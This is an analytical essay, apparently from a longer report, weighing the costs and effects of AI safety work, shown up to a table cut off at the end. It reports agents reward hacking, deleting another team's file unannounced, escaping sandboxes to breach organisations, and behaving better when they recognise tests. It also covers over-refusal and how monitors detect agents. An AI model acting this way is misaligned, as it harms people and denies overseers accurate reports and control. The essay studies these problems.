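Benchmarks contain a large share of harmful prompts, but nearly all real requests are harmless. A filter that looks accurate in a test can therefore be wrong about most of the real requests it blocks.

Suppose Heron receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It then stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are correct is

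hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

| Harmful requests per million | Wrongly blocked share of harmless requests | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

Reducing the false-block rate to a tenth makes each block about eight times as likely to be correct. But if harmful requests also become ten times rarer, the improvement disappears. Even an excellent filter for a very rare crime will therefore block mostly harmless requests.

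Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on what a missed harmful request could lead to. If each mistaken block costs a user $1 in lost time, then at a false-block rate of 0.5%, users lose about $53 for every harmful request the filter stops. That is too much if the request was for an insulting poem or for instructions that anyone can find in a library. At a rate of 0.05%, users lose about $5, which might still be too much to block a request for an insulting poem.

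Now suppose the harmful requests are for help starting a pandemic. If only one in a million of them would lead to an outbreak, and it would do $1 trillion of damage, blocking one of these requests prevents $1 million of damage on average. A filter would then be worth having even if 999 of every 1,000 blocks were mistakes.

In the pandemic case, the five harmful requests that Heron's filter misses matter much more than the 5,000 harmless ones it blocks. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would probably succeed at least once. So the developer should accept more false blocks to reduce misses. For the insulting poem, it should do the reverse. A filter that is equally strict about everything will therefore have the wrong strictness for at least one of these cases.

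A block is also weak evidence that the user meant harm. If 98 of every 100 people the filter blocks are innocent, the developer shouldn't close an account over a block without investigating further. It could instead send the request to a second, more careful check or to a less capable model, which would inconvenience an innocent user much less than a refusal.

### The users behind the average

Biologists, security researchers and doctors routinely ask about topics that safety filters are designed to block. Suppose Heron's filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, or about 500 in every million. If 1,000 of those million requests come from biologists, and biologists receive half of the mistaken blocks, the filter wrongly blocks a quarter of their requests. It would almost never wrongly block other users. A biologist could therefore be right to call Heron useless even if its developer is also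 right that refusals are extremely rare.

The clearest evidence that safety measures affect a particular profession is OpenAI's admission that its limits on GPT-6.2 Astra hinder some security researchers. The evidence for biologists and medical users is less direct. The harmless prompts in FORTRESS test how a model responds to sensitive topics, but not how often it interrupts work in a laboratory or clinic.

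Developers can reduce these mistakes by telling a filter what to allow. Anthropic trains its weapons filters on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The kinds described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) include explaining the properties of household chemicals, which is permitted, and buying or purifying restricted chemicals, which is forbidden. A filter that has learned this distinction should let Heron tell the student why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together.

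Models can also give a partial answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, discusses someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The person might be preparing a display or building a bomb. OpenAI previously trained its models to decide whether to refuse, mainly by judging the request. With GPT-5, it began training them to be as helpful as they can while keeping their answers safe. OpenAI says this improved safety and helpfulness, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. That is the company's own assessment, but the approach makes sense because someone who needs only general advice can get it without the details that would help a bomber.

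### What filters and monitoring cost in computing power

The best-known figures come from two Anthropic papers on these filters and an OpenAI announcement about monitoring. Sharma and colleagues described the 2025 filters, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described their successors. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The percentages in these three sources are easy to confuse because they are shares of different things.

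| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | All real traffic on Claude.ai |
| Sharma and colleagues | 23.7% more computing | The computing needed to run the model without filters |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% flagged | Real traffic, in a trial run alongside the live service |
| OpenAI | Roughly 20% more computing | The computing used to run the models being monitored |

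The 2025 filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 263 requests. The 2026 system flagged one request in 2,000. Some of these refused or flagged requests must have been harmful, so neither figure is exactly a false-block rate. If 100 in every million requests were harmful and the 2026 system caught 95 of them, about 405 of its 500 flags would be mistakes.

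The low refusal rate of 2025 and the best evidence of robustness also came from different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, which held up well but refused far more legitimate requests than later versions. It used automated tests instead for the version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals, which refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% without the filters. Cunningham and colleagues reported both the 0.05% flag rate and more than 1,700 hours of human attacks for the same system, so their figures are a fairer measure of how much strong protection burdens users.

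Most of the savings came from using less computing to check harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues first built a filter that checks a model's answer together with the question, because attackers had been disguising harmful answers to look innocent on their own. This filter was harder to evade but used about 50% more computing than the previous generation. They then added a first check that used about a third as much computing as the main one and passed on only about 10% of traffic. The average exchange therefore needed 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the computing required to run the main check on everything. With newer classifiers and better engineering, the total fell to less than a fifth of what their original filter used.

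The last step replaced the first check with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, which adds almost no computation. The finished system used less than one-fortieth of the computation needed by the filter that read questions and answers together.

The 40-fold saving is relative to a system that cost 50% more than the 2025 one. If the 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the more expensive system would add about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. The true figure may differ because the two papers used different models, but few customers would notice an overhead of around 1% in the price.

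Monitoring AI agents is more expensive because it involves more than reading one exchange. In OpenAI's system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which check the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access or data theft. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

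The 20% is therefore relative to the computing used for the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the figure accurately at first, but then refers to dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring. Even if a cluster ran only monitored work and its monitoring, 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work would be a sixth of the total. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

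Monitoring still takes up a large share of computing power, about a sixth of the total. If computing power limits progress, ten months of work now takes twelve with monitoring. That two-month delay each year is more than four times as long as the two-week pause that received most of the attention. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead, but they could still be affected if the company has less capacity to serve them.

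OpenAI's total monitoring cost has almost certainly risen. The company used to focus its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. The cost per task may fall, however, because OpenAI starts with cheap detectors and reserves expensive checks for suspicious cases. Anthropic made its filters much cheaper in the same way.

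User-facing restrictions have also become broader. Defenders of Claude Fable 5 cite figures that imply up to one session in 20 may have used a safer model at some point, which is 100 times the flag rate of the 2026 weapons filter. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and these users received an answer from another model. But they show why progress on a single filter doesn't mean that users meet fewer restrictions overall.

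### Does safety training make models less capable?

Safety training changes the same weights a model uses for everything else, so teaching a model to refuse can in principle make it worse at mathematics. Researchers can check for this by testing the model before and after safety training. For example, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and also tests them on competition mathematics to see whether safety training harms their reasoning.

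Stanford HAI reports that making a model safer can make it less accurate, and that nobody has a framework for deciding how to trade one against the other. By OpenAI's own measurements, a better method, safe completions, can improve both safety and helpfulness. The loss from safety measures, or "alignment tax," therefore depends on the method, and a single figure for it would soon be out of date.

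A separate filter avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model's weights. It can block answers, but those it lets through are as good as before. When a developer limits an ability on purpose, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, a lower score on security tasks shows that the restriction works.

### What developers lose by waiting

Developers say little about how much revenue they lose to delays. OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so other research probably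 waited longer.

The closest available figure is in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which reports outside experts' estimate that investigating the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. Anthropic earned $15 million about every four hours in the first half of 2026, so even the higher figure is minor for a company of that size. The estimate covers only one part of OpenAI's spending on the incident. The investigation's cost is better understood as a result of too little safety work than of too much, since a stronger sandbox might have made the investigation unnecessary.

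The revenue lost to a delay is harder to estimate. Suppose Heron would have brought its developer an extra $50 million a week, and the developer holds it back for six weeks. The developer loses $300 million in sales, or $180 million in profit if serving those customers would have cost $120 million. If a rival also uses the six weeks to win over customers who would have paid the developer $10 million a week for the next year, the developer loses another $520 million in sales. The largest cost may therefore be one that the developer can only guess at, because it depends on what customers would have done without the delay. Companies that say a delay was expensive may well be right, but outsiders can't use that claim to decide whether the delay was too long.

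### How far the costs support the charge of excess

The charge of excessive caution is most convincing for filters on subjects where a bad answer does little harm. Such a filter can inconvenience dozens of people for every request it rightly stops, and a company may keep it anyway because harmful answers attract more blame than unnecessary refusals. *XSTest* (2023) argues that some exaggerated safety is tolerable if it makes a model much safer, since refusing a harmless request doesn't obviously cause harm. That is reasonable for one of its examples, a model that is too protective of public figures' personal information, but less so when a carer needs to know whether two drugs are dangerous together, because a refusal can contribute to an injury.

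The charge that developers do too much for safety is weak for filters against weapons that could kill thousands of people. Stopping one request in 2,000 and adding perhaps 1% to the cost of running a model is worthwhile if the filter prevents even a very unlikely disaster. The strongest objection comes from specialists, who may be affected most. Developers could reduce this burden by vetting biologists and giving them wider access, as they already do for some security researchers. This would take staff time and exclude some people who deserve access, but it would be much safer than removing the filter for everyone.

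Monitoring is the most expensive safety measure with a published price, so it would be the strongest example of developers doing too much if cheaper checks caught nearly as much. Critics would need to show that cheaper checks can do this, since OpenAI's earlier, cheaper monitoring left gaps.

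## Whether safety work reduces harmful behaviour and incidents

Safety work is worthwhile only if it makes models behave better or cause fewer accidents. Outsiders now test finished models, and researchers can compare versions of the same model trained with and without a safety method. A series of accidents also occurred in 2026 at companies that already did a lot of safety work.

### Tests by outsiders

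On 1 December 2026, the day Artificial Analysis launched its index, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models do on 17 safety benchmarks. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. They withhold the test items to keep them out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward hacking benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without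 telling anyone.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

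Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may be no better than Gemini 4 Neon. But the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be due to chance.

The ranking changes for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rates reported, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Google therefore has some of the models hardest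 to hijack and also the one that cheated most, so a single grade for "safety" would hide information buyers need.

Another group, the non-profit FAR.AI, had already found large differences between developers in July. It ran 1,500 attacks based on publicly known methods against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

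Gray Swan has several possible conflicts of interest. Under a written policy, it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers safety methods to companies that build open-weight models, and those models did badly in the tracker. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first for reward hacking. None of this shows that the results are biased, and Nvidia got the worst score for prompt injection even though it developed 12 benchmarks with Gray Swan. But outsiders can't inspect private test items, so it helps that FAR.AI, using different tests and mostly different models, also found OpenAI and Anthropic far ahead of xAI.

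### Whether effort explains the scores

The developers with better scores also seem to put more effort into safety. Olson put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI and Meta had "not presented evidence that they invest more than minimally in safety research", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). But a handful of companies is too few to establish a general relationship, and these differ in much besides safety effort. OpenAI has more money and more users than xAI, and its models may cheat less for reasons largely unrelated to the size of its safety team.

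Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, released about two months later, cheated in 4.1%. Google's rate fell from 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% with its Gemini 4 models. So a developer's models can improve quickly, but each new model also has different training data and abilities, and Flash is a cheaper line than some of the Gemini 4 models. Some of the improvement might have come from greater ability rather than safety work, as with the older benchmarks that tracked capability. Ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok 4.7 is a recent model and cheated in half its runs.

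Some developers may also have trained their models more than others against attacks like those in the benchmark. A company that buys private tests can do this even if it never sees the public benchmark's items. A higher score then reflects a real improvement only if the model also resists attacks by criminals, and not just attacks in Gray Swan's style. Gray Swan's public contests partly check for this, because participants invent their own attacks and don't know which model they are attacking. In November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

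Even good safeguards can fail under repeated attack. In Gray Swan's test of requests for help with chemical weapons, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 tries with Astra and 12 with Neon. The better safeguard mostly delays attackers, which is useful if the developer is watching for people who keep trying.

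### Ten failures and an automated researcher

A cleaner way to test a safety method is to apply it to one model and measure the difference. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents did this for ten failures: deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or are in its fellowship programme.

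For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents saw the scores but never the test questions, and they could build on one another's work. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

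The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 40% to 85% on a benchmark has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' target was the geometric mean of the shares closed. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring the hardest benchmark. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

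Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when an automated auditor tried to provoke the failure in a longer conversation.

For comparison, the researchers asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and in every case the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But this compares the average of the agents' best results over several runs with the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method did 20% better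 than the best human one, which is a much smaller advantage.

The people also had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents made about 150 attempts. Taking the best of so many attempts overstates how well the winning method works. If 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error typically moved each score by about five points, the highest score would be around 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They have stronger evidence that the methods work than that the agents are better researchers than people.

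In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If that result holds up, a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one. However, the 65% was measured by the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was optimising for, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

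The agents themselves sometimes cheated. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the true number may be higher, because models are poor at finding this kind of cheating. Yang (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test by Meta in which models search the logs of research agents for the exact commands used to cheat. An average log has 264 commands, and typically only one involves cheating. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false accusations. Claude Opus 4.8, which did the checking in the alignment study, scored below 53. Its job in the alignment study was somewhat easier, because it could also read the agents' reasoning, where they often admitted what they were doing.

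Other attempts to improve behaviour have had mixed results. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an earlier automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. But *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that reinforcement learning didn't correct reward hacking in smaller models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) concludes that reminding agents to be safe gives only "superficial protection". A company's work on a problem is therefore weak evidence of improvement until somebody has measured whether its method helps.

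### Failures nobody has specified

The automated researchers could work only on failures that people had already described and built tests for. The more important question is whether the gains would carry over to other failures, because a developer can't build tests for a danger it hasn't thought of.

The study gives some reason for doubt. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise unless they also had to satisfy other tests of the same failure. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so in the Opus trial the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures they measured. This check would not have detected a worsening in failures they didn't measure.

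Different kinds of misbehaviour seem to be connected, so preventing one may prevent several. Faisal mentions other research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But nobody has shown that preventing one kind of misbehaviour also prevents failures that researchers haven't yet identified. A model that has learned not to cheat on coding tests might still deceive its developer about something else.

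Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Half-hour experiments can't reveal these, and an agent that needs a week for each attempt can't make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. They also didn't test whether their gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers now use to make models more capable.

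### The break-ins of 2026

Between April and early August 2026, models from four developers broke into at least eight organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists most of the cases.

| Developer | What happened | How it came to light | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July | Agents escaped an offline sandbox and communicated when they should have been isolated |
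| Anthropic | Claude models breached three organisations, starting in April | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Staff had misconfigured the tests |
| Meta | A Muse model hacked a company | Meta disclosed it on 5 August | A misconfiguration in tests by a contractor, Irregular, gave the model internet access |
| Google | Gemini hacked three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal | The test reached real companies, and the public learned of it four months later |

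The break-in at Hugging Face involved the most agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack. In Anthropic's case, malicious software from one of its models ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The known harm from all these cases is unauthorised access and the work of investigating it and repairing the damage. There are no known injuries or enormous financial losses.

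In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government site. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

Most of the failures in the table concern how a test was set up rather than how a model was trained. Someone left a connection open or trusted a contractor's configuration without checking it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) similarly argues that, in the summer's incidents, whatever should have stopped the models was always something a person could switch off. But a model that stayed within its task would have ignored the open connection, so these accidents required a badly behaved model as well as a faulty barrier. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox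 in 1% of runs, and 1% of sandboxes have a hole. It would get out about once in 10,000 runs, or 14 times in 141,000. Halving either rate would halve the escapes, so a company that can't yet make its models trustworthy can still reduce escapes by checking its sandboxes.

### Negligence or learning

People who think safety work is inadequate can point out that four of the world's richest technology developers made much the same mistake and were slow to notice it. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic took months to find that Claude had breached other organisations. The fixes after July did not prevent the configuration error that gave an OpenAI model limited internet access on 20 September.

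A more favourable reading is that testing exposed dangerous behaviour before it did great harm. The companies were testing how well their models could hack, and they learned about both the models and the sandboxes from the break-ins. OpenAI's announcement may also have encouraged other companies to disclose. Anthropic reported its breaches nine days later, and Meta followed six days after that. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and tightened security.

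The companies did correct real faults, and OpenAI's monitoring is much broader than before. But the small amount of harm isn't evidence that the safeguards worked, because they had already failed by the time the agents reached other organisations. The harm probably stayed small because of what the agents were trying to do. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more damage, so a company's first serious accident may not be mild. The record is therefore better evidence that developers respond to public accidents than that they prevent them.

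### Why good test results can mislead

A test can miss rare behaviour because it has too few runs. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is still 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model that behaves perfectly in 500 test runs could still misbehave in 0.6% of runs overall. Anthropic's review found three breached organisations in 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 141,000 runs without a failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends better ways of measuring probabilities, among other improvements.

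Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is much less capable than current models, but given one of each, it would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In a study of the same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when the model thinks it isn't being tested.

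Suppose Heron misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks when it thinks it is in a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate will be

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

although its rate in real use is close to 10%. Now suppose the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical. Its measured rate falls to about 0.6%, and the developer could announce that misbehaviour had dropped by more than half when only Heron's ability to spot a test had improved.

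Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were aware of a test and behaved worse in trying to beat its scoring, and OpenAI has found tests in which its models ignored warnings more often than in real use. OpenAI acknowledges in GPT-6 Astra's system card that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results show about behaviour outside tests. In the Opus trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise tests. This precaution is sensible but works only if researchers can detect when a model recognises a test, and the model may not mention it.

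Most tests also involve one agent at a time. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. So even if a model rarely cheats in Gray Swan's benchmark, a company may not be able to predict how 1,000 copies of it will behave together.

Finally, developers choose much of what they test and publish. Heron's developer could run 20 tests and publish only the 15 with good results, without lying. It could also keep adjusting the training until Heron passes a particular test, which makes that test a worse guide to how Heron behaves elsewhere. Outside evaluators help, but the developer usually decides what they may see. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluations will lead to meaningful oversight, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*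 (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Gray Swan's tracker avoids part of this problem because Gray Swan chooses the tests and publishes the bad results too. But models may still recognise that they are being tested, and one that does so especially well could rank higher than it deserves.

### Where more effort would help

These problems make the scores less precise but still useful. The effect of test recognition would have to be extremely large to account for the whole difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. It also can't explain why finding a jailbreak cost $58 for one model and more than $14,200 for another, since a model that refuses an attacker because it suspects a test would probably refuse many real attackers too. Safety work evidently can greatly reduce some harmful behaviour.

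The effect of another million dollars depends on the problem, so the effectiveness k in the earlier spending example varies across safety work. It is probably high for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, not including the chips. One of the study's human researchers cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At these prices, a developer that leaves a well-known failure unfixed can't plausibly blame the cost of finding a method, though checking the method and applying it to a frontier model would cost much more.

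More effort against misuse would probably help most at the developers that are furthest behind, since criminals can switch to the weakest model. FAR.AI thinks existing engineering could prevent the weaknesses it found, so xAI and Google could reduce this risk without new research. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain less from slightly improving filters that are already strong.

Better containment is worthwhile even for leading developers, since their own models can escape too. The benefit of research into unforeseen failures is much less certain. Such research could be the most valuable safety work, but no experiment has yet measured how much it reduces the danger from such failures.

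## What evidence would tell the views apart

People with opposite views of safety work often cite the same events. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's defenders could point to a test that had stopped a release, and its critics could point to a model that didn't stay within its instructions. An observation helps settle the dispute only if it is much more likely under one view than under another.

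| View | What it predicts | What would count against it | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts are excessive | Loosening a safeguard makes a model more useful without increasing harm | Harm rises after a developer loosens a safeguard | Developers have records of refusals and abuse but publish little of them |
| Efforts are performative | Safety findings rarely change a release, except after a scandal | Findings often delay or change releases at real cost, without public pressure | Outsiders know of some changes, but not how many findings developers ignored |
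| Safety work is underfunded | More staff or computing power for a neglected problem clearly reduces failures | Failures stay as common after a large increase | Experiments on small models exist, but comparable spending figures don't |
| Commitments are weakly enforced | Companies drop promises that become expensive, unless outsiders can enforce them | Companies keep expensive promises that nobody could force them to keep | Safety frameworks are public, but most internal decisions aren't |

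Some of these predictions overlap. Removing a filter that is only for show does no harm, and people who call the filter excessive expect the same result. The two views differ mainly about usefulness, which should rise noticeably if the filter was a real burden. A lack of changed releases is also ambiguous, because a developer may have fixed the problems during training. To interpret it, an outsider would need to know how many serious problems the safety staff found and what happened to each.

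### Why a quiet decade would prove little

The most obvious evidence is that AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. As with test runs that show no failures, this rules out only high risks. If the yearly risk p is constant and the years are independent, the chance of ten quiet years, (1 − p)¹⁰, falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

At 95% confidence, ten quiet years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%. It would take 29 quiet years to rule out a yearly risk of 10%, and about 300 to rule out one of 1%.

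A decade without an AI catastrophe should change some people's estimates of the risk. The chance of such a decade is 99% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only 35% if it is 10%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should end up about 74% confident in the lower one.

But the risk probably changes from year to year because the models change. If it started at 0.1% and doubled annually, the world would have a 77% chance of getting through the first eight years, and the risk in the ninth would be about 26%. The early years would have been quiet mainly because the models were weak.

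Counts of reported incidents can mislead in the other direction, by rising while models become safer. Suppose agents running Heron cause 50 incidents per million hours of work. In one year they work for 2 million hours and the developer discloses 20% of the incidents, so the public hears about 20 out of 100. A year later the agents cause 20 incidents per million hours, but they work for 8 million hours and the developer discloses 60%, so the public hears about 96 out of 160. The reported count has nearly quintupled, although the rate of incidents per hour has fallen by 60%. The actual number of incidents has also risen, so someone who cares about total harm would still have reason to complain.

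California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if the state proves all 80, judging whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals would also require knowing how much work its agents did and how many similar incidents other developers had but never noticed or disclosed.

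### Incidents per million agent-hours

Aviation authorities compare accidents with flight hours, since an airline that flies more will usually have more accidents. AI developers could likewise compare incidents with agent-hours, where one agent-hour is an hour of work by one copy of a model. They would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and should include near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox, because these are common enough to compare. If two developers' agents each worked for 2 million hours, and one developer had 40 incidents and the other had 60, the difference would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. However, a developer could prevent many small accidents without preventing the kind that leads to a catastrophe.

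A developer with good monitoring will find more of its own incidents and so look worse. Evaluators could correct for this by planting known misbehaviour and checking how much of it the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 80%, a developer that recorded 40 incidents probably had about 50.

Some of the necessary work has started. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Repeating the same attacks every few months would show whether the monitors were improving.

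### Comparing a developer that loosens a filter with one that doesn't

Suppose Heron's developer loosens its biology filter while a rival leaves its own unchanged. The table gives invented results for the three months before and after the change.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron: harmful incidents per million sessions | 40 | 46 | +6 |
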